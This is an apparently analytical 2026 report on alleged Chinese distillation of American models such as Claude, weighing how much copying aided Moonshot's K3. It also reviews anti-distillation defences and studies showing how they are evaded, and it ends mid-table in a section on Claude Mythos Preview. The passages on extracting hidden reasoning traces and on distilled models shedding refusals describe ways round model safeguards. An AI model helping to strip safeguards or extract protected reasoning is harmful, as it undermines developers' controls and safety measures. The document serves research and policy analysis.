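K3.1 Pro improved most on long tasks with tools and much less on difficult questions. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents do realistic jobs through the command line, rose from 13% to 67%. But in Moonshot's own comparison, it scored 38.1% on a scientific version of Terminal-Bench, against 63.3% for Opus 5.5 and 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra.

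K3 scored 57 in July but only 44 in the table because Artificial Analysis had changed the index in between. Scores are comparable only within one version. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that three other closed models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, each had a score of 53 on the day K3.1 Pro came out.

K3.1 Pro soon fell further behind. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*, a later list, gives K3.1 Pro 46 points, apparently on a newer version of the index. If Fable 5.2's score also comes from that version, the gap was 19 points rather than 10.

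### Did Fable 5 help to train K3?

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that Moonshot took data from 18 American models to train K2 and K3, according to CyberScoop. The agencies say the campaign began in mid-2025, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Their most specific claim about K3 is that a significant amount of its training data came from Claude Fable, as reported in ChannelNews' *US Agencies Accuse Chinese AI Firms Of Large-Scale Model Distillation*.

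The dates make this claim doubtful. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. In that time, Moonshot would have had to collect Fable's answers, filter them, fine-tune K3 on them and then run or repeat its reinforcement learning. Lambert concludes that Fable 5's answers probably had no effect on K3's training, though they could help train later models. Moonshot could still have added a small number of Fable's answers late in training, since DeepSeek's final training runs for R1 took less than 12 days.

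Anthropic's September report doesn't support the claim either. Its account of Moonshot names only Opus models. Anthropic says only one of its misuse cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and that case was apparently Zhipu's. Some Opus models had been available for much longer than Fable 5, so the timing is evidence against Fable 5 as a source for K3 but not much evidence about whether Moonshot trained K3 on other Claude models.

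### Moonshot's explanation

Moonshot credits K3's progress largely to two design changes. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that the first, Kimi Delta Attention, reduces the memory and computation a model needs to process long texts. The second, Attention Residuals, changes what passes between the model's layers of calculation. Normally each layer receives the sum of everything the earlier layers produced, but in K3 it can draw selectively on their outputs.

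Moonshot estimates that these changes, a sparser mixture of experts, and better "training and data recipes" together made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. The estimate doesn't separate the effects of design and data, and Moonshot did not disclose the training data when it announced K3, so text from Claude could account for some of the gain. 佘 (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that a Moonshot representative said K3's leap came mainly from original design work and that K3 was not a distilled copy of existing models.

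The design can't explain why K3.1 Pro is better than K3, because Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the improvement to far more computing power in the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. This fits the large gains on agent tasks, but fine-tuning on Claude's work as an agent could have produced a similar pattern, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from the scores alone.

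### Where distillation helps most

Lambert accepts that Chinese developers learn from American models, and thinks some Chinese models call themselves Claude because they were fine-tuned on Claude's text, including its reasoning. But Lambert sees this fine-tuning as only a starting point for reinforcement learning, and doubts that Chinese developers use the strongest models to grade answers at that later stage, because it would cost too much for too little benefit.

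Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, which also distils from other models, similarly argues that people have exaggerated the effect of copying. Millidge thinks the largest gains come from reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts. The hard part, in Millidge's view, is building varied tasks and scoring systems that a model can't cheat, and copying Claude's answers provides neither.

Millidge accepts that a model needs some early success before reinforcement learning can improve it. This is where a teacher can save the most. Suppose the training procedure makes eight attempts at each problem, as in the earlier example of DeepSeek's method. It learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed. If the model solves a problem with probability *p*, the share of groups that teach it something is

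$$1 - (1-p)^8 - p^8$$

A model that succeeds in 0.5% of its attempts learns from only about 4% of the groups. If fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions raises its success rate to 10%, it learns from 57% of them, about 14 times as many. But a model that already succeeds in 40% of its attempts learns from 98% of the groups, so a teacher can hardly raise that share.

Without a teacher, a developer can have the model try each problem many times, keep the correct solutions and fine-tune the model on them. At a success rate of 0.5%, the model would need 200 attempts on average for each correct solution. Millidge thinks this method is workable but somewhat wasteful of computing power, and cites R1-Zero as proof that a strong model can learn to reason without a teacher's examples.

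How much Moonshot gained therefore depends on what K3 could already do. Lambert gives CritPt as an example of a new domain where American models are far ahead and a teacher's solutions would be especially useful. K3.1 Pro gained only two points on CritPt. That is slight evidence that American models didn't contribute much in physics, though Moonshot may have concentrated on other subjects.

Anthropic takes the opposite view, based on its own tests, which used fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected. It argues that better reasoning improves a model at nearly every task, including those the copied exchanges don't cover. Raoof and colleagues' experiments give this some support, since their small model gained far more from reinforcement learning after it had learned from another model's traces. But K3 is hundreds of times larger than that model and probably needed less help to get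 started. Anthropic has not said how large its student models were.

### How much text the exchanges contained

The alleged campaigns were large enough to supply a full set of fine-tuning data. Epoch AI assumes that MiniMax's exchanges with Claude, which it rounds down to 10 million, contained about 10,000 tokens each:

$$10\ \text{million} \times 10{,}000 = 100\ \text{billion tokens}$$

The table compares this with three training sets. It also applies Epoch AI's assumption to Moonshot's exchanges in the summer of 2026. Olmo 3 is a fully open American model that Lambert helped build.

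| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Examples for distilling R1 | 4 billion |
| Fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 | 20 billion |
| MiniMax's exchanges, to February 2026 | 100 billion |
| Moonshot's exchanges, May to July 2026 | 230 billion |
| Pretraining data for DeepSeek-V3-Base | 14.8 trillion |

Lambert's own estimate, in Interconnects, was 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together up to February, based on 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Lambert thought that many tokens could meaningfully improve the later stages of training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the same period were too few to matter much. Even 230 billion tokens is less than 2% of V3-Base's pretraining data, so copied text is more useful for teaching particular skills than for replacing the base model's general knowledge.

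These totals probably overstate how much new text the developers collected. An agent sends its earlier work back to the model at each step, so an estimate that counts whole exchanges counts that work repeatedly. If a job takes 50 steps and each adds 400 tokens, the finished record has 20,000 tokens. But the first exchange contains 400 tokens, the second 800 and the last 20,000, so the 50 exchanges total about 510,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 each. If every exchange came from a job like this, MiniMax's 100 billion tokens would contain about 4 billion tokens of new text, the size of the R1 set. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges would represent 460,000 jobs and about 9 billion tokens of new text.

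That is still plenty. Lambert estimates that a fine-tuning set for this purpose usually contains around a million prompts with good answers, and DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples for its distilled models. Moonshot could also have discarded many failed or repetitive jobs. But some of its exchanges came after K3's launch and could have helped only later models.

There was enough text for copying to have had a substantial effect, but the amount alone doesn't show whether it did. Lambert notes that adding a teacher model's outputs to the training data has often made the student model worse, so a developer has to experiment to find out which text helps.

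### Epoch AI's estimate of the saving

In April 2026, before K3 came out, Epoch AI estimated that distillation probably reduces the computing power a developer needs to match the frontier several-fold, but less than tenfold. It called its evidence patchy and drew on three comparisons.

The first is the set of small Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Compared with ordinary training, distillation reduced the pretraining they needed to reach a given score by a factor of several on graduate-level science questions and a hundred or more on mathematics. Epoch AI is wary of these figures because the reduction varies so much between tests, and a student model can do well on one test without acquiring the teacher's other abilities.

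Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats a factor of six as an upper limit on what distillation saved in that case.

The third comparison is with OpenAI's "mini" models. Epoch AI thinks, based on their speed, that they may be several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from. When people compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, they preferred GPT-5's only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do much worse on some tests. OpenAI has full access to its own teacher models, an advantage over a company that can only query a teacher through an API.

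The three comparisons measure different things. Olmo 3 used less data and the mini models have fewer weights, and neither saving translates exactly into computing power. Epoch AI adds several reasons for caution:

- A much smaller student can't retain all of its teacher's abilities. Epoch AI would be surprised if one a hundred times smaller did.
- Distilled models may be tuned to particular tests and do worse elsewhere, especially on factual knowledge.
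- American companies could keep their strongest models private or sell them only to selected customers.
- A developer still has to build its own tasks and run its own reinforcement learning.

The first problem doesn't apply to K3, which is itself a very large model. K3's results fit the second problem better, because it ranked higher on an index dominated by coding and agent tasks than on Epoch AI's broader index.

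The estimate implies that distillation can narrow the gap in computing power without closing it. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power and distillation makes that power three times as effective, the leader still has more than three times as much effective computing power. The follower has to make up the difference through better methods or accept a weaker model. Moonshot's claimed 2.5-fold efficiency gain can't simply be added to this calculation, because Moonshot measured it against its own earlier model and American developers have been improving their methods too.

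Epoch AI and Lambert agree that distillation helps and that reinforcement learning remains necessary, but they disagree about how important distillation is. Epoch AI considers it the most convincing explanation it examined for how developers with little computing power could keep up. Lambert does not think it is crucial to the later stages of Chinese developers' training.

### Did the developers that took more do better?

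The available scores show no clear relationship between how many exchanges a company copied and how good its models are. If copying were the main source of progress, the companies that collected the most exchanges should tend to have the best models.

Xiaomi had the fewest exchanges of any company for which Anthropic gave a count in September. Yet Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) showed Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 tied for first among open-weight models in April, with 54 points each. In July, K3 was six points ahead of GLM-5.2, although Moonshot had used Claude much more than Zhipu had. MiniMax had by far the largest count in February, but scaling01 lists none of its models among the leading Chinese models before K3.

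Alibaba, which had the largest count, provides some evidence for the opposite view. In August its small Qwen 3.8 model, with 27 billion weights, scored 52 (Willison, 2026), one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion. One would expect this result if the small model had been distilled from a larger one. But Anthropic named only Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 as products of Alibaba's campaign, and Alibaba could have used its own larger models as teachers.

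The comparison is weak for other reasons too. The counts cover different periods and uses, and they leave out undetected traffic and exchanges with GPT and Gemini. K3 is also almost four times the size of GLM-5.2, which could explain its lead without copying. Just Security adds that the benefit of copying probably depends on the skill being copied, the model's design and how well a developer can fit the copied data into its own training.

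A developer may also collect more because it has fewer alternatives. The blog Interconnected, whose author had visited most of the leading Chinese AI developers, argued that independent companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek distil because they lack good data. China has no equivalent of the American firms that pay experts to write training examples, while a developer inside a large technology company can use that company's own data. Heavy copying would then partly reflect a developer's weakness, not only help explain its success. But the author also expected companies like Alibaba to need distillation much less, and Anthropic later accused Alibaba of the largest campaign.

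### Did progress slow when copying became harder?

The timing of Chinese progress provides another indirect test. According to scaling01, leading Chinese developers began improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index some time between August and October 2025. That is shortly after the US agencies say Moonshot's campaign began. But scaling01 doesn't consider this a good way to date the copying. Catching up is easier than leading, the index measures skills that suit reinforcement learning, and the calculation covered only the two fastest-improving Chinese companies.

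American companies strengthened their defences against distillation in mid-2026, and Chinese progress appeared to falter. According to 佘, for more than two months after K3, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released one leading model after another while Chinese companies released only smaller, cheaper ones. By October the best closed model was 12 points ahead of the best open-weight one. Some observers concluded that Chinese developers had lost access to the teacher models they depended on.

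That account overstates the pause. By 17 August, DeepSeek had released an updated V4 Pro, its largest model, which scored 53, compared with 44 for the earlier version in July. Artificial Analysis had updated the index in between, but GLM-5.2's score rose by only two points over the same period, so the update probably explains little of DeepSeek's gain. The 12-point gap also reflects how quickly American companies were releasing new models. A wait of two or three months between a developer's largest models is not unusual.

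K3.1 Pro then narrowed the gap to three points. 佘 calls this the most direct counterexample to the theory that Chinese models get all their capabilities from distillation. If Moonshot had depended on a steady supply of Claude's reasoning and the new defences had cut it off, such a large improvement would be surprising.

Neither condition is certain. Moonshot had allegedly collected over 23 million exchanges by the end of July, and it could keep training on the stored text long after the accounts that produced it had closed. K3.1 Pro also inherited whatever K3 had learned from American models. The defences may have stopped only part of the copying, since The Information reported in October that Chinese developers were extracting abilities from GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot could also have replaced Claude with K3 itself or with one of the open-weight models that Lambert considers good teachers.

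K3.1 Pro's release therefore counts against the strongest version of the government's claim, that Chinese progress depends mainly on continued access to American models. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that copied data gave Moonshot a useful start. To show how much the copied data helped, Moonshot would have to train the same base model twice, with and without text from American models, and publish the results.

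## Attempts to stop copying

In 2026, American developers added new defences against distillation, and members of Congress proposed sanctions on foreign companies that copy American models. The defences probably make copying slower and more expensive, but nobody has shown that any of them stops a determined rival. Most also deprive honest customers of a view of the model's reasoning, some privacy or some accuracy.

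### Summaries and encrypted reasoning

The APIs for Claude, GPT and Gemini models give customers a summary of the reasoning trace, not the trace itself. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a second protection that Anthropic added for Claude Fable 5. When Claude works as an agent, it writes short comments between its actions, such as why it is about to open a file, and these also reveal its reasoning. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, replaces each comment of 50 to 500 tokens with a shorter paraphrase.

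Some evidence suggests that hiding a teacher model's reasoning hurts its student. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes a small model trained to carry out tasks on websites. It completed 41.5% of them after training on the teacher's actions and reasoning, and 33.6% after training on the actions alone. With a different setting, the teacher seemed to think more but show only a condensed version of its reasoning, and its student completed 24.4%.

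Anthropic tested its own defences by fine-tuning base models on real Claude transcripts. With the defences on, the fine-tuned models improved clearly less at agentic coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such tests stop too early, because a real copier would follow distillation with reinforcement learning. They trained student models, all versions of a Llama model with 3 billion weights, on mathematics data built only from the summaries and answers that customers of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 receive. After reinforcement learning, these students did about as well as students trained on full traces from the Claude and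 GPT models. In a similar test with an open-weight teacher, the student trained on summaries was behind after distillation but caught up during reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning can work even if a student succeeds only some of the time, which helps to explain this. Suppose full traces would raise a student's success rate to 10% and summaries only to 5%. A test at that point would show that the defence had halved the success rate. But if the student made eight attempts at each problem, it would succeed at least once on 34% of problems, compared with 57% at the higher rate. It could learn from those successes, so further training could make up much of the difference.

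These experiments used small student models, covered only mathematics, and included none of the companies' best models. Summaries may give more protection in long agent tasks, where Anthropic did measure a benefit. Still, *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) also found that students learned something useful from commercial models' summaries, even without reinforcement learning.

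Summaries give customers less information for checking how an agent reached its result. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts this as a trade-off for preventing distillation. Summaries can also benefit customers. Javaheri and colleagues cite evidence that summaries keep models from revealing memorised passwords and access keys.

Claude needs its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation, so Anthropic's API gives the customer an encrypted reference to that reasoning, which only Anthropic's systems can turn back into text. Anthropic admits that Moonshot and DeepSeek extracted original traces despite this protection. It also counted 770,609 exchanges over ten days in June in which Zhipu had Claude clean up reasoning that Zhipu had already captured. Even if some of these exchanges covered the same reasoning, a large amount had clearly leaked.

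With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking", which stops new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation. This probably inconveniences some honest programmers who edit earlier messages to shorten long conversations. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) says that Anthropic has also strengthened the isolation between its models. Anthropic has not published figures on how much extraction these changes prevented.

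Javaheri and colleagues' work suggests that repairs of this kind help once a company knows about a weakness. They could extract full traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, but Google had already fixed the same weakness in Gemini. The researchers reported their results to all three companies before publishing.

### Classifiers and identity checks

To detect copying, Anthropic uses account metadata to find networks of resellers and has trained classifiers, models that sort requests by type, to recognise attempts at extraction. It strengthened the classifiers when it launched Fable 5. When it is confident that requests belong to a copying campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. It also tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation so that it can act against them together.

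Even an accurate classifier can flag many honest customers, because copying makes up a small share of all requests. Suppose 1,000 of every million requests come from copiers, and the classifier catches 90% of those but also flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 900 copying requests and 999 honest ones. A company can require stronger evidence before it acts, but then it will miss more copying. Anthropic's report does not give error rates for the company's classifiers.

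A single request often contains no evidence of its purpose. A mathematician and a copier might both ask for a full proof of the same theorem, and leaving out steps would frustrate both. Javaheri and colleagues therefore recommend looking for patterns across many requests. They believe companies currently detect these patterns mostly after the copying has happened, and note that copiers make detection harder by spreading requests over many accounts and locations.

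In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and traffic on the scale of a large company. These signs would match Alibaba's heavily used accounts better than Moonshot's network, which spread its requests thinly.

Finding such patterns also requires a company to keep records. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from customers' use of its most capable models for 30 days. Anthropic says it wants to catch hacking and weapons work spread over many requests, and to detect stolen accounts. The same records could also help it recognise copying. Customers who had arranged for Anthropic to store nothing would lose that privacy.

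Blocking a subject can work better than trying to judge a customer's purpose. Fable's hacking safeguards, which drove Zhipu away, block many cybersecurity requests, whoever makes them. But Zhipu then turned to models that its staff thought had weaker safeguards. A company therefore has to protect its older models too, and copiers may still just switch to a competitor's models. The safeguards also prevent honest security researchers from getting help with their work.

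Anthropic can require customers to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. Accounts that fail the check lose access. This makes each fake account more expensive, but honest customers have to hand over personal documents. The checks also do little against stolen access keys, because each key belongs to a real customer's account.

None of these measures stops a developer from buying other people's conversations with Claude. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) suggests that direct extraction is easier to stop than this trade. Tighter access could also encourage theft. Anthropic expects in its risk report that stealing a model's weights will become more attractive as other ways of copying the model become more expensive.

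Defences that stop only some copying may still be worthwhile. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, notes that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier can collect. But Anthropic's definition of a successful attack starts at roughly 10,000 transcripts, and the largest campaigns collected millions of exchanges. A defence would have to block nearly all of those exchanges to keep the copier below that threshold.

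### Altering the answers

The US agencies also recommend that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected copiers to make the copied data less useful. Most customers would be unaffected, but anyone wrongly suspected would receive worse answers without knowing it. The agencies say Chinese developers already check the quality of the responses they collect for signs of such countermeasures.

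*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to automatically shift a teacher model's word choices towards text that trains a student model badly. The teacher's developer can't know which student a copier will use, so it calculates the effect on a small model of its own, called the proxy.

The developer first finds the direction *g* in which a small change to the proxy's weights θ would most increase its errors on a chosen task, such as mathematics. For each possible next token *x*, it then computes

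$$\Delta(x) = \frac{\log p(x;\ \theta + \varepsilon g) - \log p(x;\ \theta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where ε is a very small number. If Δ is positive, the token becomes more likely as the proxy gets worse at mathematics. Training on that token therefore tends to move a student's weights in the harmful direction. The teacher picks each token with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{\log p_{\text{teacher}}(x)}{T} + \lambda\,\Delta(x)\right)$$

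*T* is the temperature, and λ sets the strength of the defence. At λ = 0, the teacher writes normally. Suppose that at *T* = 1 it would normally choose "so" with probability 0.6 and "thus" with probability 0.4. If λΔ is −0.5 for "so" and 0.5 for "thus", the probabilities become 0.36 and 0.64. Either word fits the sentence, so a reader would not notice the change.

At higher strengths, the defence also makes the teacher less accurate. Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-weight teacher and a 3-billion-weight student from a different model family. When they set the defence strong enough to leave the student less accurate than before training, the teacher still answered 70% of the problems correctly. Raising the temperature, which makes the teacher's choices more random, did the same harm to the student only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation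 Defense?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off, where the student's accuracy fell by about 40% when the teacher's fell by about 20%.

Accuracy alone understates the damage to the text. In Savani and colleagues' samples, a teacher with 82% accuracy wrote a normal solution except for a few stray words, such as "beverage" before a sentence. At 71%, one trace began with unrelated words and an apology for being unable to help with sales calculations, then reached the right answer. At 28%, much of the text was gibberish in English and Chinese. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) makes the same criticism and proposes a method meant to keep the reasoning fluent.

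Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, this time following distillation with reinforcement learning.

| Strength | Teacher's relative loss of accuracy | Student after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | About as good as without the defence |
| Medium | 30% | About as good as without the defence |
| High | 86% | Still worse |

At the low and medium strengths, students trained on the altered text still ended up better than with reinforcement learning alone. At the highest strength, the student did badly mainly because its teacher was so poor. Javaheri and colleagues think even the 10% loss would be too much for a commercial service. The student and teacher in this test had only 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights, so the result may not hold for much larger models.

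Allouah and colleagues found that earlier tests had overestimated the defences by assuming that the student would train on the altered text without adapting to the defence. When they let the student adapt, it reached about 50% higher accuracy than those tests suggested. They also found that generating protected text for a set of school mathematics problems took about 2.9 times the teacher's normal computing time with the strongest existing defence, and about 1.6 times with their own alternative.

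That alternative, called Product-of-Experts, combines the teacher's probabilities with those of a weaker model. It makes a token less likely if the teacher favours it but the weaker model would rarely choose it, because a student model learns most from such tokens. It produced more readable text than the method that needs more compute, but no defence was best on all three of leakage, compute and quality.

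A developer can also rewrite a trace after the model has finished it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), students trained on rewritten traces scored about 10%, close to random guessing, on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro. The teacher's accuracy improved. However, Allouah and colleagues found that such rewriting can make traces much less readable. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) proposes changing only the most influential parts of a trace, so that the rest stays coherent and a copier is less likely to notice. Javaheri and colleagues knew of no earlier test of such defences that included reinforcement learning.

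### Watermarks that pass to the student

A watermark may provide evidence of copying afterwards, though it doesn't prevent it. In a common scheme, a secret key and the last few words of the text divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list before each new token. The teacher slightly favours green tokens. A reader can't see the pattern, but anyone with the key can count how often green tokens appear. Researchers have found that a student trained on this text picks up a weaker form of the same preference.

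Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, turn this into a statistical test. They give the suspected student *n* pieces of text and record how often it continues with a green token, on average. Call this share *g*, and call the share of the vocabulary on the green list γ. The test starts from the assumption that the student's choices have nothing to do with the secret key. If so, *g* should be close to γ, and the probability of a result at least this high is no more than

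$$p = e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$$

Suppose half of the tokens are green and the student picks green 52% of the time. With 1,000 pieces of text, *p* is 0.45, which is no evidence of copying. With 10,000 pieces, *p* is about 0.0003, and chance is a poor explanation. The tester can read the probabilities directly from an open-weight student, but must sample replies from a closed one.

A stronger watermark is easier to detect but makes the teacher's text worse. Xu and colleagues limit this damage by favouring the green tokens that a proxy student already considers likely, because a student learns those more readily. On school mathematics problems, this lowered *p* from 0.09 to 0.01 with no further loss in the teacher's accuracy. But a company that tested 100 models that had not copied its teacher, and flagged any with a *p* of 0.01 or less, could expect up to one false accusation, so it would need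 a much lower *p* to make a serious case.

The tester also has to rule out innocent reasons for a high score. *TextSeal* (2026), which applies a similar test to reasoning traces, leaves out green tokens that already appear in the text given to the student, because the student could be copying them from that text rather than drawing on its training.

A convincing result would show that text from the watermarked teacher had reached the student's training data, but not who collected the text, whether they used fake accounts or how much the student gained. DeepSeek says that its web data contained many answers by OpenAI's models, and a watermark could get in that way without deliberate distillation. Conversely, a developer that used Claude only to grade its own model's answers would leave no watermark.

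The teacher's developer must also have added the watermark before the copying. Javaheri and colleagues warn that subtle patterns in text are often fragile. Outsiders need the key to check the result; without it, they have to trust whoever ran the test. In its published report on the campaigns against Claude, Anthropic relies on account records and the content of requests, not watermarks.

### Contracts and copyright

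Anthropic, OpenAI and Google forbid customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models. The Frontier Model Forum notes that unauthorised distillation often breaks such terms. But a contract binds only those who accept it. A reseller may accept the terms under a false name, then sell transcripts to a developer that never accepted them. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had already posted online. Even if a breach were clear, an American company would struggle to enforce a judgment against a developer in China, so its main practical remedy is to close the accounts.

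Copyright also gives developers little protection. American law protects works by human authors, and the US Copyright Office does not register text that a model generated without enough human creative input. Where copyright does apply, it covers the wording, not the methods of reasoning that a copier wants its model to learn. American developers have also argued in court that training on copyrighted books is fair use, which makes it awkward for them to claim that training on their own models' text is not.

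### The White House, Congress and China

The White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 was a first step towards a government response. In it, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, argued that distillation lets foreign companies offer models that look comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. He also claimed, as quoted by ASIS International, that copiers can "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. Anthropic warns that copied models are unlikely to keep its safeguards. Research on student models partly supports this. The 2023 imitations of ChatGPT learned some of its refusals, but a later student trained only on reasoning became much more willing to answer dangerous requests.

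The memorandum promised help for American companies but did not itself punish anyone. According to The Next Web, it commits the government to sharing intelligence with AI companies about foreign campaigns. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) adds that officials would encourage developers to share information with one another, help them detect extraction and work with them on ways to hold offenders responsible. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, goes further and calls for specific penalties and a policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

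Sharing information matters because one company may see only part of a campaign. When Zhipu combined Claude with another American company's model in its hacking project, neither company could see the whole process from its own records. The US agencies want model developers, cloud providers and services that resell access to compare suspicious activity. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already cooperate against copying.

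In Congress, the main proposal is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, introduced on 15 April. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would require the government to assess extraction attacks, publish a list of those responsible and allow sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass it, arguing that it would give American developers more time to make their models safe. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

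A second, bipartisan bill is more modest. It would have the standards agency NIST help companies counter foreign distillation, Johnson (2026) reported on 22 October in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. One sponsor said that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American developers and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. This bill would also lapse in January.

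The government could act without a new law by adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, which would require American companies to get a licence before exporting certain goods and technology to them. According to Zhou, by mid-October the government had not added any Chinese developers to the list because of distillation, and the executive branch had issued no comprehensive new policy on the subject. In a report on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended that the government share more threat information and "impose costs on illicit extraction".

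Sanctions could lead China to retaliate. In September, according to Martindale, China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. Sanctions could also end the limited cooperation that Chinese regulators offered in July.

### How broad a rule should be

Lambert objects that broad rules against distillation would restrict ordinary research. Developers and academics routinely train models on text from other models, and Lambert's own group did so for Olmo 3. A law against training on a closed model's outputs without permission could have covered the Stanford students who built Alpaca using text from an OpenAI model, or the team that trained s1 on Gemini's reasoning traces. Both projects published their work, and other researchers learned from it.

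One reply is that the law can target fraud separately. In its risk report, quoted by thezvi, Anthropic defines a distillation attack as unauthorised, systematic extraction that gets around controls such as regional restrictions. The US agencies similarly accept distillation as a legitimate research technique. Prosecutors don't need a new rule about training data to act against someone who opens accounts with stolen payment cards or uses stolen access keys.

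A rule limited to fraud would not restrict most research, but it would miss some of the copying that American companies complain about. A developer could still buy transcripts from a broker and claim not to know how the broker got them. Lawmakers could also ban buying transcripts that the buyer knows came from fraudulent accounts. Prosecutors would then have to prove what the buyer knew, which would be hard if the buyer and its records were in China.

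## Claude Mythos Preview and models kept from the public

A developer can keep a model off the market instead of policing its customers. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It announced the model on 7 April 2026, gave access only to selected organisations, and reports no attempts to distil it. Even so, by July OpenAI had beaten Mythos Preview's successor on one test, and in September Anthropic wrote that an open-weight Chinese model had similar skills. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are now debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, which could extend a developer's lead without outsiders noticing.

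### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks, the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

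Anthropic feared that criminals and hostile states would use such a model for attacks, and it expected other developers to have similar models soon. It therefore limited access to give defenders a head start. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join. In October, Anthropic opened applications for a wider programme that gives qualified security professionals access to the later Mythos 5.1.

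Anthropic published test scores, a report on the model's abilities and safety, and technical descriptions of some flaws that developers had already fixed. For many other flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a description of the flaw. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can check that it matches the hash.

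### How large the lead was

An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, a way of using the flaw to break into a system. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the two skills separately. For exploits, it combines about 15 benchmarks into an index and finds Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also appeared in April, was two to three months ahead of the trend.

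Some people had concluded that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good, partly because several tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic's partners received was much better at building exploits, but many of the older benchmarks were too easy to show the difference.

Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is less certain. Together, 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic was also paying for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Rivals therefore probably had less catching up to do in finding flaws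 than in exploiting them.

### Which models caught up

The table lists the main candidates. ExploitBench and CyberGym are both benchmarks built from real flaws in existing software.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
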